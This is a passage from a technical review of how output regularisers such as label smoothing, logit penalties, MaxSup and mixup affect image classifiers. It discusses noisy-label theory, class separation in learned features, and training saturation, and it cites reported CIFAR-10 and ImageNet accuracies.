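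Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that noisier labels need less smoothing. In their theory, if the best smoothing weight for a ten-class dataset with clean labels is 0.1, the best weight falls to zero when 9% of the labels are wrong and is negative beyond that. A negative weight pushes the network towards more confidence. At −0.4, the target is 1.36 for the labelled class and −0.04 for each of the others.

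The two theories disagree because they assume different things about how networks learn. Chen and colleagues assume the network memorises each label separately, so smoothing limits the damage from wrong labels. Wei and colleagues assume the network learns the average label of similar images. If 20% of similar-looking frog images have other labels, that average is already smoothed, and label smoothing would smooth it again. Real networks probably do some of both.

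Wei and colleagues tried positive weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and negative weights down to −6 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the best test accuracy for each sign.

| Wrong training labels | No smoothing (%) | Best positive weight (%) | Best negative weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.44 | 93.05 | 93.55 |
| 20% | 85.08 | 88.88 | 88.94 |
| 40% | 80.42 | 82.11 | 84.52 |
| 60% | 75.34 | 74.21 | 77.42 |

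The gain from ordinary positive smoothing grows from 1.6 points with clean labels to 3.8 at 20% noise, then shrinks to 1.7 at 40% and becomes a loss of 1.1 at 60%. Negative smoothing does at least as well at every noise level, which is a problem for the argument from overconfidence. The clean-label results are somewhat suspect, because every weight tested, positive or negative, beat no smoothing by at least 0.9 points, so something besides confidence may have differed between the runs. With noisy labels, the paper also reports the better of two training procedures for each smoothed network.

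### Why a strong penalty resists noise

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) says there was little theory of why smoothing helps with noisy labels, beyond the idea that it is "conservative". *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise* (Shoham, Avidor and Israel, 2021) tried to provide a theoretical explanation.

They start from an earlier result about symmetric losses. A loss is symmetric if adding it up over all possible labels gives the same total whatever the network's output. When wrong labels fall evenly on the other classes, the average of such a loss over noisy labels is a scaled-down version of its average over the true labels, plus a constant. The same outputs minimise both, so the noise does no harm as long as the true label remains the most common one. One symmetric loss is the average logit minus the labelled logit:

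ℓ(z, y) = (1/K) Σ_k z_k − z_y

Cross-entropy is not symmetric, but it nearly equals this loss plus ln K when all the logits are close to zero, and a heavy penalty on the logits keeps them there. Shoham and colleagues prove that cross-entropy with such a penalty becomes robust to evenly spread noise as the penalty's weight goes to infinity.

Penalties used in practice are much weaker than that. At the best logit difference for ten classes and a smoothing weight of 0.1, cross-entropy is 0.094, whereas the approximation gives −1.76. The proof also assumes a penalty that is smallest when all logits are zero, such as the logit penalty. The paper only sketches how to extend the proof to label smoothing and the confidence penalty, and it reports no experiments. The proof explains why an extreme penalty would resist noise, but does not show that an ordinary one works for the same reason.

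### Label smoothing as an information bottleneck

A different theoretical case does not depend on wrong labels. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, interprets label smoothing as a way to discard information about the training images. An information bottleneck turns an input X into a representation T that keeps as much information as possible about the label Y, within a limit on how much it keeps about X:

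maximise I(T;Y) subject to I(X;T) ≤ r

The mutual information I(X;T) is the amount by which knowing the representation T reduces uncertainty about the input image X. A representation that carries less information about the training images can retain fewer of their peculiarities, and earlier theoretical work gives upper bounds on overfitting that depend on I(X;T).

Kudo takes T to be a class drawn at random from the network's output probabilities. The main result needs two assumptions:

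- The network is flexible enough to give any training image any set of probabilities.
- No image appears in the training set with two different labels.

With hard labels, the best output for each image puts all its probability on the label. For ten equally common classes, I(X;T), the information T contains about the image, and I(T;Y), the information it contains about the label, are both ln 10, or 2.30 nats. With a smoothing weight of 0.1, both fall by the entropy of the smoothed target, 0.50 nats, to 1.80. T can never contain more information about the label than about the image, so when the two are equal, T contains no more information about the image than it needs for that much information about the label. Raising the smoothing weight from 0 to 1 lowers both from 2.30 nats to zero, covering every such trade-off.

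Kudo trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs, and they followed this line for weights from 0 to 0.9. As expected, the result did not hold when the second assumption was false. On CIFAR-10H, which has labels from several people for each CIFAR-10 test image, Kudo found better trade-offs than label smoothing achieves, probably because smoothing treats all wrong classes alike, while people confuse some classes more than others.

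The theorem is correct but has little bearing on accuracy, because the compression affects only the network's confidence. A classifier in use picks its most probable class instead of drawing one at random. At the smoothed optimum, the most probable class is still the labelled one for every training image, so the prediction carries the full 2.30 nats of information about the label.

Kudo pasted handwritten digits over CIFAR-10 images and trained a network to ignore the digits and classify the pictures. With label smoothing, the features in the penultimate layer contained much less information about the digits, but accuracy on the pictures did not improve significantly. Kudo suggests that training settings chosen for unsmoothed networks may have hidden a benefit. In another experiment, each image contained a digit surrounded by fragments of itself. Maps of which pixels mattered most suggested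 that the smoothed network relied less on the fragments, but accuracy was almost the same with smoothing (98.05%) as without it (97.99%).

### What remains when the labels are clean

Theories about noisy labels give little reason to smooth clean ones. For a ten-class dataset, Chen and colleagues' rule gives a smoothing weight of about 0.011 if 1% of the labels are wrong, and zero if none are. The usual weight of 0.1 corresponds to 9% wrong labels. Chen and colleagues ask whether smoothing can help when there is no noise, but leave the question open.

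An older experiment also suggests that label smoothing may not restrain fitting at all. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *DisturbLabel*, tested random relabelling itself. On CIFAR-10, the training error of LeNet, a small early image classifier, fell to about 3% under ordinary training. With random labels it fell more slowly and stayed higher, while test error was lower, which fits this view. But when they used fixed soft labels with the same average target, which amounts to label smoothing, accuracy was nearly the same as with ordinary training. In their experiments, the benefit came from the randomness, not the softer target. LeNet is far smaller than the networks people usually train with label smoothing, so the result may not carry over.

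Defenders of the view can reply that fitting even correct labels too closely may be harmful, especially when there are few examples. When Xie and colleagues trained on only 600 MNIST images, random relabelling cut the test error from 10.92% to 6.38%. With the full training set, the error fell only from 0.86% to 0.66%. These results support the general case for restraining the fit, though again they come from random relabelling rather than label smoothing.

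Beck and colleagues provide a better reply, since their theory covers correct labels and penalties on the logits. They analyse a linear classifier whose inputs contain one informative direction and many directions of pure noise. In the simplest case, where the informative direction has no noise of its own, plain cross-entropy needs about twice as many training samples as input dimensions to find that direction, while cross-entropy with a logit penalty needs only as many samples as dimensions. With a training set between those two sizes, both classifiers get every training sample right, but the penalised one does better on new samples.

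This supports the claim that limiting logits can reduce overfitting on clean data. It also weakens the idea that the benefit comes from fitting fewer training labels, since training accuracy is 100% either way. Beck and colleagues also found that once a penalty was applied, its strength had very little effect on accuracy. If more restraint meant less overfitting, one would expect the strength to matter more.

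### What the view predicts

If output regularisers work by limiting how closely networks fit the training data, training accuracy at the same epoch should be lower with them. On ImageNet, where training often ends short of 100% accuracy, some of that difference should remain at the end. On CIFAR-10, where most networks reach saturation, regularised networks should take more epochs to reach it. Higher test accuracy without either effect would count against this view, but limiting logits might still help in some other way. The effect could be hard to detect. In the noisy CIFAR-100 runs, a weight of 0.1 lowered training accuracy on the given labels by about 0.1 points, which is less than the error careless measurement can introduce.

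The benefit should also grow with the share of wrong labels, at least until there are so many that further smoothing hides the correct ones. If almost no labels are wrong, smoothing should help very little in this way, and a large improvement would need another explanation.

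## The view that output regularisers reshape the learned features

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training set, and some classify new images better than others. On this view, an output regulariser raises test accuracy by changing which of those settings training reaches, while the network fits its training labels about as well as it would without the regulariser. Most of the evidence comes from the features in the penultimate layer. Output regularisers clearly change those features, but it is much less certain that the change causes the gain in accuracy.

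### Tight clusters in the penultimate layer

The last layer has one weight vector per class, which can be thought of as a template for that class. The squared distance between an image's features x and the template w_k is

‖x − w_k‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 x·w_k + ‖w_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, and the last term is usually about the same for every class. Leaving the bias aside, a higher logit x·w_k therefore means the features lie closer to template k. Because label smoothing gives all the wrong classes the same target, each image should sit close to its own template and equally far from every other template. Hard labels do not encourage the distances to the wrong templates to be equal.

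*When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, by Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, visualises this effect by projecting the features of images from three classes onto the plane that passes through the three classes' templates. One of the networks was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Without smoothing, its features for aeroplanes, cars and birds formed broad clusters. With a smoothing weight of 0.1, the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. Larger networks trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet showed similar patterns.

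In one ImageNet example, the tightening removed information about how similar each poodle image was to images of tench, a kind of fish. With hard labels, toy poodles and miniature poodles clustered near each other, and some poodles lay closer to the tench than others. With smoothing, the poodles formed an arc at a constant distance from the tench.

Tighter clusters did not reliably come with higher accuracy. Label smoothing changed test accuracy from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and ImageNet accuracy was 80.9% with or without it. The clusters were also looser on held-out images, where one CIFAR-100 class that had formed a very tight cluster in training spread out towards the other classes.

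*Label Smoothing++* (2025) repeats the analysis on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and finds the same compact, evenly spaced clusters. It proposes a variant of label smoothing that keeps the clusters compact but lets similar classes stay closer together. It also treats compact clusters as essential to good generalisation, but the CIFAR-10 result above casts doubt on that as a general rule.

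### Measuring class separation

A projection shows only three classes at a time. Kornblith and colleagues measured the clustering of all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a single number, the class separation index:

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

Both terms are average cosine distances, where the cosine distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. The average is over pairs of images from the same class for d_within, and over pairs from the whole dataset for d_total. The index is 0 if images of the same class are as far apart on average as images in the whole dataset, and 1 if all the feature vectors within each class point in the same direction. Multiplying all the features by a constant doesn't change the index, so a regulariser cannot raise it just by making the logits smaller.

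They trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each loss and measured separation on the training images. The last column gives the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on the same features to recognise 196 car models from the Stanford Cars dataset.

| Loss | ImageNet test accuracy (%) | Class separation | Stanford Cars accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 |
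| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 |
| Dropout on the penultimate layer | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 |
| Extra L2 on the final layer | 77.7 | 0.572 | 50.3 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 |

With plain cross-entropy, two images of the same class are on average 65% as far apart as two images in general. Label smoothing reduces this to 58% and cosine softmax to 36%. Every alternative separates the classes more than plain cross-entropy does, and all except squared error also have significantly higher test accuracy. Inception v3, which has a quite different design, gave similar separation values but smaller gains in accuracy.

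The differences between the networks appeared early and their ranking hardly changed, so the different numbers of training epochs do not explain them. Separation on the training images peaked at epoch 32 and then fell with plain cross-entropy, but was highest at the end of training with every other loss. An unregularised network therefore seems to form moderately tight clusters and then loosen them as it continues to fit the training data.

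Kornblith and colleagues also compared the networks layer by layer, measuring how similarly two networks arrange the same set of images. The earlier layers were much alike whichever loss was used, and consistent differences appeared only from around the 13th of the network's 16 blocks. For example, 92.8% of the final features were non-zero in a plain network, compared with fewer than a quarter in networks trained with logit normalisation, cosine softmax or squared error.

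When two networks both misclassified an image, they were also more likely to give the same wrong answer if they had trained with the same loss. This is good evidence that the loss affects which solution a network reaches, not only its overall confidence.

### What tighter clusters cost

On Stanford Cars, the features of a plainly trained network gave 60.3% accuracy, against 54.8% with label smoothing and 15.3% with squared error. Average accuracy over eight datasets fell as class separation rose, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

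The clearest exception was a dataset of cat and dog pictures, on which label smoothing raised accuracy from 92.0% to 92.9%. ImageNet has classes for 25 of its 37 breeds. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that features with high separation are overfitted to the training *classes* rather than to the training images. If a network represents pictures of different sports cars in nearly the same way, it will recognise sports cars more easily but be worse at telling one model from another.

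Another of their experiments supports this reading. They replaced the last layer of each ImageNet network with a new one trained on 40 validation images per class. On other validation images, the plain network's features did worst, and features with greater separation did substantially better. Tight clusters therefore make the original classes easier to learn from few examples, which could raise test accuracy.

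Label smoothing's disadvantage on new tasks disappears when the whole network is trained further. When Kornblith and colleagues did this on each new dataset, average accuracy was 86.2% starting from a network trained without label smoothing and 86.3% starting from one trained with it. This makes sense if the loss functions mainly affect the late layers, since those layers change most during further training.

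Müller and colleagues found a similar loss of information in knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. With label smoothing, the teacher's error fell to 0.59%, but the student's rose to 0.91%. The smoothed teacher's probabilities contain little information beyond the label, because every image of a class has nearly the same similarity to each of the other classes.

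### Why a finite target changes the solution

These measurements do not explain why limiting the logits should improve a classifier. Beck and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for linear classifiers, a case that corresponds to training only the last layer of a network on fixed features.

Take two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and multiply each input by its label, so that a positive logit always means a correct answer. The logit is z = w·x, where w is the weight vector. With a penalty of strength α, the loss for one image is

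(1 − α) ln(1 + exp(−z)) + α f(z)

The function f is convex and symmetric about zero. As with label smoothing, the loss has a single minimum at a finite target z*. With the simple choice f(z) = z², the target is about 0.67 at a strength of 0.2 and about 2.8 at a strength of 0.01.

A linear classifier usually cannot give every training image exactly the target logit, because it uses the same weight vector for all the images. It can only cluster the logits as tightly as possible around the target.

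The next step assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The logits are then Gaussian too, with

mean m = w·μ and standard deviation s = √(wᵀΣw)

Doubling the weight vector doubles both m and s. The ratio s/m therefore depends only on the direction of w, while its length moves the whole cluster nearer to the target or further away. For a fixed mean, a wider spread raises the average of any convex loss. The best direction is therefore the one with the smallest s/m, and it works out as

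w ∝ Σ⁻¹μ

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a method from 1936 that gives less weight to directions in which images of the same class vary a lot. Suppose two independent features separate the class means by the same amount, but the second has twice the standard deviation within each class. Fisher's method gives the second feature a quarter of the weight of the first.

If some weight vector classifies every training image correctly, training with plain cross-entropy turns the weights w towards the direction with the widest margin between the two classes. That direction depends only on the training images closest to the boundary, whereas Fisher's direction depends on the mean and spread of all of them.

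The result is exact for Gaussian inputs, or for any inputs if the loss is quadratic. Beck and colleagues argue that it should hold approximately in other cases, because most smooth losses are roughly quadratic near their minimum. The result also explains why they found that accuracy changed little with the strength of the penalty. The strength changes the target, and therefore the length of w, but accuracy depends only on the direction of w.

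### How the penalty halves the data needed

The same reasoning explains why a logit penalty can halve the number of training samples a classifier needs when one direction in the inputs is perfectly informative and the rest are noise. A weight vector along the informative direction can give every training sample exactly the target logit, which minimises the loss. If there are more samples than input dimensions, no other vector does this, and the classifier labels every new sample correctly.

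With fewer than two samples per dimension, a linear classifier can usually separate the training samples even if their labels are random, so without a penalty it can fit them partly through noise. In one simulation with 1,400 dimensions and 2,000 samples, the classifier overfitted without the penalty and reached perfect test accuracy with it. Ordinary weight decay did not have the same effect.

When the penalty was very weak, the classifier first used noise to fit the training samples and only much later began to classify new ones correctly. Training accuracy was already at its maximum by then, so the gap closed entirely through rising test accuracy.

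If the informative direction is also noisy, the penalty helps only when the noise in the other directions is strong enough. Below that level, plain cross-entropy does better.

Beck and colleagues then tested real images. They froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and used its 512 features to classify CIFAR-10 images with a linear classifier, training on 1,000 images and testing on 9,000. As predicted, accuracy jumped when they added a penalty and then levelled off as they made it stronger. They also enlarged the part of the features that does not distinguish the class averages. This substantially reduced the plain classifier's accuracy but had much less effect on the penalised one.

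This is encouraging, but the experiment used 1,000 training images for 512 features, which is close to the conditions in which the theory predicts the largest benefit. Ordinary CIFAR-10 training uses 50,000 images. More importantly, the features were frozen, so the experiment shows that a logit penalty can lead the last layer to a better solution, but not what happens when the earlier layers learn at the same time. Beck and colleagues call this the main open problem.

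### MaxSup and the loss on misclassified images

If output regularisers help by changing the learned features, a better-designed penalty should produce better features and higher accuracy. Earlier work found that label smoothing makes networks overconfident when they are wrong. In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) try to trace this overconfidence to the label smoothing formula.

Label smoothing adds the following term to ordinary cross-entropy, where z_y is the labelled logit and z̄ is the average of all K logits:

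ε (z_y − z̄)

They split this into two sums, one over the logits below the labelled one and the other over the logits above it:

(ε/K) Σ_{z_k < z_y} (z_y − z_k) + (ε/K) Σ_{z_k > z_y} (z_y − z_k)

The first sum penalises the labelled logit's lead over lower logits, which is the intended effect. The second sum exists only when the network is wrong, and it becomes more negative as the wrong class moves further ahead, so the loss rewards a larger mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this effect "error amplification".

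Their replacement, Max Suppression or MaxSup, penalises whichever logit is largest:

ε (z_max − z̄)

This regulariser is identical to label smoothing on correctly classified images. When an image is misclassified, it lowers the highest logit, which belongs to a wrong class, and leaves the labelled class's logit alone.

The name "error amplification" exaggerates the problem, because cross-entropy still corrects the mistake. Suppose there are ten classes and a weight of 0.1, and the labelled logit is 5, one wrong logit is 7 and the other eight are 0. The table gives the slope of each full loss with respect to the two largest logits.

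| Loss | Upward push on the labelled logit | Downward push on the leading wrong logit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| MaxSup | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Label smoothing still pushes both logits in the right direction, but less strongly than a hard label does. MaxSup pushes them slightly more strongly than a hard label does.

To test the two sums separately, Zhou and colleagues trained DeiT-Small, a transformer, on ImageNet. Test accuracy was 74.21% with plain cross-entropy, 75.91% with label smoothing, 75.98% with only the first sum, 73.63% with only the second, and 76.12% with MaxSup. The second sum lowers accuracy on its own, but removing it from label smoothing gained only 0.07 points, well within the variation between runs. Most of the benefit of smoothing evidently comes from the first sum.

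The main comparison covers five networks. Both label smoothing and MaxSup used a weight that rose during training.

| Network | Plain cross-entropy (%) | Label smoothing (%) | MaxSup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.09 | 69.54 | 69.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.41 | 76.91 | 77.69 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.96 | 77.37 | 78.18 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.40 | 71.61 | 72.08 |
| DeiT-Small | 74.39 | 76.08 | 76.49 |

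MaxSup beat label smoothing by 0.4 to 0.8 points, and the standard deviations across runs were mostly below 0.2. With a shorter, 90-epoch schedule, its lead on the first four networks shrank to between 0.2 and 0.4 points.

The plain cross-entropy baselines may be unreliable. ResNet-101 is deeper than ResNet-50 and normally more accurate, but here it scored lower. Zhou and colleagues also write that every method did worse on the shorter schedule, yet their plain cross-entropy results rose by 0.02 to 0.04 points on all four networks, and the standard deviations did not change. Comparing MaxSup with label smoothing is probably more reliable than comparing either with plain cross-entropy.

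MaxSup also made each class less compact than label smoothing did, but separated the classes more. In ResNet-50, the average distance between training images of the same class was 0.311 with plain cross-entropy, 0.263 with label smoothing and 0.293 with MaxSup. Class separation was 0.403, 0.469 and 0.519 respectively. It was highest with MaxSup because the features were more spread out overall. A network can therefore separate its classes by moving them apart as well as by making each class more compact.

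Features that keep more variety within each class should be more useful for other tasks, and they were. A linear classifier trained on the features to recognise CIFAR-10 classes reached 81.4% accuracy when the network had been trained with plain cross-entropy, 74.6% with label smoothing and 81.0% with MaxSup. Much of that difference came from how the linear classifier was tuned. A wider search over its settings raised the figures to 91.74%, 90.14% and 91.00%, respectively.

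### Whether separation explains the gain

Squared error is the main difficulty for this view. Its class separation of 0.845 is far higher than that of any other loss Kornblith and colleagues tried, but its test accuracy of 77.2% is not significantly better than the 77.0% of plain cross-entropy. On Inception v3 it was nearly a percentage point less accurate than cross-entropy. If accuracy rose because the classes were tighter, squared error should have had the highest accuracy.

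Kornblith and colleagues accept that accuracy does not rise steadily with separation, and that their finding therefore does not immediately show how to design a better loss. They claim only that every loss that improved on plain cross-entropy also increased separation.

Separation might still help up to a point. In tests of cosine softmax at different temperatures, which control how tightly it limits confidence, test accuracy rose from 74.9% to 77.6% as separation rose from 0.236 to 0.562. Accuracy then stayed at that level as separation rose further to 0.770. At one temperature, cosine softmax had almost the same separation as plain cross-entropy, 0.358, and the same accuracy, 77.0%.

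That pattern fits an effect that levels off, but comparisons between losses fit it less well. Sigmoid cross-entropy and cosine softmax tied for the highest accuracy despite separations of 0.427 and 0.641. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the logit penalty had the highest separation, at 0.645, but was less accurate than label smoothing. How far a loss separates the classes is a poor predictor of how much it will improve accuracy.

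The separation of the training images also does not carry over fully to new images. Zhou and colleagues found that label smoothing raised separation by 0.066 on the training images but by only 0.016 on the validation images. Much of the tightening in the projections may therefore be a closer fit to the training set that has little effect on test accuracy.

Networks can also generalise better without greater class separation. Kornblith and colleagues found that AutoAugment, which applies a learned mix of image alterations, raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7% while separation hardly changed, from 0.349 to 0.353. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) adds a loss term that works against neural collapse, the extreme form of clustering in which the features of each class shrink to a single point, and its networks still generalise. It argues that generalisation depends on flatness,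 meaning roughly that small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and that clustering is just one way to achieve flatness.

Neither result rules out that output regularisers improve accuracy by increasing separation, since accuracy can improve in more than one way. A more direct test would be to apply label smoothing while preventing the clusters from tightening, and check whether accuracy still improved. On current evidence, increased separation is a reliable sign that an output regulariser has changed the solution, but it does not reliably show whether the new solution is better.

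### The expected effect on the gap

If output regularisers work by changing the solution a network learns, they can narrow the gap by raising test accuracy while training accuracy stays the same. Label smoothing did this in the ResNet-50 networks of Kornblith and colleagues, where training accuracy was 93.6% with and without it, although most of the other losses lowered training accuracy somewhat. On this view, a regularised network's training accuracy on CIFAR-10 should saturate about as fast as a plain network's, and the regularised network should make fewer mistakes on new images.

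A result with no gain in test accuracy would be hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet's features changed dramatically but its accuracy did not, so if this view predicts only that the features change, it is compatible with almost any result for the train-test gap.

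## The view that fast fitting on small datasets leaves little to gain

On a dataset as small as CIFAR-10, most networks end up classifying every training image correctly, with or without an output regulariser. On this view, the regulariser can therefore offer little benefit, because it cannot narrow the accuracy gap by lowering training accuracy, and networks that train for long enough should classify new images in much the same way whichever loss they used. The mathematics behind the first claim is sound. The second holds fairly well for large networks on CIFAR-10, but not for much smaller datasets, where the choice of loss can matter a great deal.

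### A smoothed target permits perfect training accuracy

With a smoothing weight ε, the labelled class's target exceeds every other class's by exactly 1 − ε, which is positive for any weight below 1. Cross-entropy against this target splits into two parts:

H(q′, p) = H(q′) + KL(q′‖p)

The first part is fixed and is the lowest value the loss can take. The second is zero only when the network's probabilities p equal the target q′. A network that reaches the minimum on every training image therefore gives the labelled class the highest probability each time, so its training accuracy is 100%. This holds even for very strong smoothing. With ten classes and a smoothing weight of 0.8, the target is still 28% for the labelled class and 8% for each of the others.

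Real networks only come close to the minimum, so it matters how close they need to be. A network gets an image wrong when some other class has a higher probability than the labelled one. With ten classes and a weight of 0.1, the cheapest way to reach that point is to give the two classes 0.46 each and leave the other eight at 0.01. The loss is then above its floor by

0.91 ln(0.91/0.46) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.46) ≈ 0.58 nats

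Every misclassified training image has a loss at least this far above the floor. If the average training loss is 0.01 above the floor, for example, at most 1.7% of the training images can be misclassified.

Weight decay moves the minimum, because it makes large logits expensive. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, analyse this in a simplified model that treats the features of each training image as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any features at all. Their solution implies that the best logit difference between the labelled class and any other is

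d = ln(1 + K(1 − s)/s), with s = ε + λ√(KN)

Here N is the number of training images and λ is the geometric mean of the penalties on the last layer's weights and on the features. The formula is the usual one for label smoothing with s in place of ε, so weight decay in this model acts exactly like extra smoothing. For CIFAR-10, √(KN) is about 707, and a λ of 0.0001 has the same effect as a smoothing weight of 0.07. The best logit difference is then about 4.9 with hard labels and 3.9 with a smoothing weight of 0.1. The labelled class has the highest logit in both cases. The best logits all become zero only when s reaches 1, at which point the network can no longer distinguish the classes.

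Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind MaxSup, prove a broader result for the same kind of model in *Are All Losses Created Equal*. They show that the best solution is full neural collapse, with each class at a single point and all the points equally far apart, under plain cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to images the network already classifies well. With label smoothing, there is also no worse local minimum where training could get stuck.

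If real networks behaved like this model, the choice of loss would hardly affect what they learn about the training images. But the theorem does not cover new images, and two networks that place the training images identically can still place a new image of a frog differently.

When training accuracy is 100%, the train-test gap equals the test error, so narrowing the gap by one percentage point on CIFAR-10 means classifying 100 more of the 10,000 test images correctly.

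### Networks that can fit any labels

The idea that explicit regularisers are secondary comes largely from Zhang and colleagues, who trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without random cropping and weight decay.

| Network | Regularisers | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | None | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception | Weight decay | 100.0 | 86.03 |
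| Small Inception | Cropping | 100.0 | 89.31 |
| Small Inception | Both | 100.0 | 89.05 |
| AlexNet | None | 100.0 | 76.07 |
| AlexNet | Weight decay | 100.0 | 77.36 |
| AlexNet | Cropping | 99.82 | 79.66 |
| AlexNet | Both | 99.90 | 81.22 |

The same networks could also fit random labels, and training took longer only by "a small constant factor". The loss took time to start falling, because what the network learned from one image did not help with any other. After several epochs the network began to fit the labels and then converged quickly, with no change to the learning rate schedule. Even on ImageNet, Inception v3 fitted 95.20% of random labels without regularisers and 91.18% with dropout and weight decay. The one clear exception was AlexNet on CIFAR-10, which failed to converge on random labels with weight decay.

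A theorem in the same paper shows how little capacity this takes. A network with two layers and 2n + d weights can produce any chosen outputs for n images of d numbers each. The construction first reduces each image to a single number and sorts the images by it. It then gives each image its own unit, which outputs zero up to a threshold just below that image's number and rises linearly from there. Working up from the smallest number, one can set each unit's weight to give its image the right output without changing the outputs for earlier images. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images in these experiments, this takes about 102,000 weights, while the small Inception network has 1.6 million.

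These results show that a network's ability to fit its training set is almost no guide to its accuracy on new images, but they do not show that regularisers stop mattering at saturation. Cropping raised the small Inception network's test accuracy even at saturation. But cropping also supplies the information that a slightly shifted image keeps its label, which a change to the loss cannot do. Weight decay is a closer comparison for an output regulariser. It changed the small Inception network's accuracy by less than 0.3 points in either direction, and AlexNet's by 1.3 to 1.6 points.

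### How quickly networks saturate

Guo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs without augmentation, using either plain cross-entropy or label smoothing with a weight of 0.05. Training error and test error both fell faster with smoothing. This counts against the idea that output regularisers restrain fitting, because networks that use them should then take longer to reach 100% training accuracy. Guo and colleagues report training curves rather than the epoch at which training accuracy saturated, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

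They also offer a partial explanation based on the condition number, the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. When this ratio is large, a step size small enough for the most curved directions is too small for the flattest ones, so training is slow. In their simplified model, label smoothing makes the ratio smaller near the minimum. The proof treats either the features or the last layer's weights as fixed and applies only close to the minimum, so it cannot explain a difference in speed early in training.

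*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) gives a reason why learning speed might affect test accuracy. It compares ordinary training, which reuses the same images, with an imaginary run that receives fresh images at every step. The network in the imaginary run cannot overfit, so its accuracy depends only on how fast it learns. In experiments on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the real network's test error stayed close to that of the imaginary one after the same number of steps.

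This suggests that a regulariser could help either by speeding up learning in general or by delaying saturation, so that the network keeps learning from its training images for longer. Faster saturation is a good sign only if it comes from faster learning in general. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues it probably did, since test error also fell faster.

*Towards Understanding Label Smoothing* (2020) provides some evidence on when in training smoothing has its effect. It describes 200-epoch runs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in which smoothing stopped after 120, 140, 160 or 180 epochs. The highest test accuracy came from a run in which it stopped after 160. If smoothing helped only by setting the final logits, removing it for the last 40 epochs should have undone the benefit. However, that run smoothed its labels towards the predictions of a network already trained on ImageNet instead of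 towards a uniform distribution, and the extra knowledge in those predictions may explain much of the result.

### What continues to change after saturation

A regulariser can still act on a network after saturation. Suppose the labelled class's logit is 10 above each of the others in a ten-class problem. A hard label still pushes that logit up, but with a slope of only 0.0004. Label smoothing with a weight of 0.1 pushes it down with a slope of 0.09, about 200 times as strong. Label smoothing can therefore move the logits of a saturated network a long way, but this affects the accuracy gap only if it changes the predicted class for some images.

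Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, provide evidence that changes in the logits late in training mostly affect confidence. They trained ResNet-101 on subsets of ImageNet, and on the smaller subsets it reached zero training error within a few thousand weight updates. Its loss on held-out images then got much worse, while its error rate on them mostly levelled off. They concluded that the network was becoming too confident rather than drawing worse boundaries between the classes.

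They then tuned a single temperature on a separate set of images, without otherwise changing the network's weights, and the loss stopped getting worse. Every predicted class stayed the same. Label smoothing could similarly improve a saturated network's test loss while barely changing the accuracy gap.

Bornschein and colleagues regularly saw accuracy drop slightly around the time training error stopped falling quickly. Larger networks and better learning rates mostly removed the drop.

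Mixup, an augmentation method that blends pairs of images and their labels, can reduce test accuracy late in training. In *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs without other augmentation. With mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs, and it also fell when they used only 30% of the training images. Without mixup, there was no such decline in either case. When they trained on 10% of the images with mixup, cropping and flipping, the decline still appeared, but much later, in runs of up to 7,000 epochs.

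Their explanation is that mixup creates wrong labels. A blend of a frog and a truck may look like neither, or mostly like a frog even though the label gives the truck the larger share. The network first learns what the blends have in common, which helps it classify real images, and later fits the wrong labels. They derive this pattern mathematically for a linear model with squared error, so the derivation is only suggestive evidence about deep networks.

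Mixup can also make 2.5 billion pairs from the 50,000 training images, so a network can classify all the original images correctly and still have a great deal left to fit. With ten classes and every mixing proportion equally likely, the lowest possible average loss on the mixed images is 0.45 nats, and the network may take a very long time to approach it.

The same decline need not occur with label smoothing, which gives each image one fixed target in which the labelled class has the highest probability. Zhou, You and colleagues found that training for longer, up to 800 epochs, improved test accuracy with every loss they tried, including label smoothing. For mixup, though, a comparison with plain training could give different results at 200 and 1,600 epochs.

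### How temperature changes the course of training

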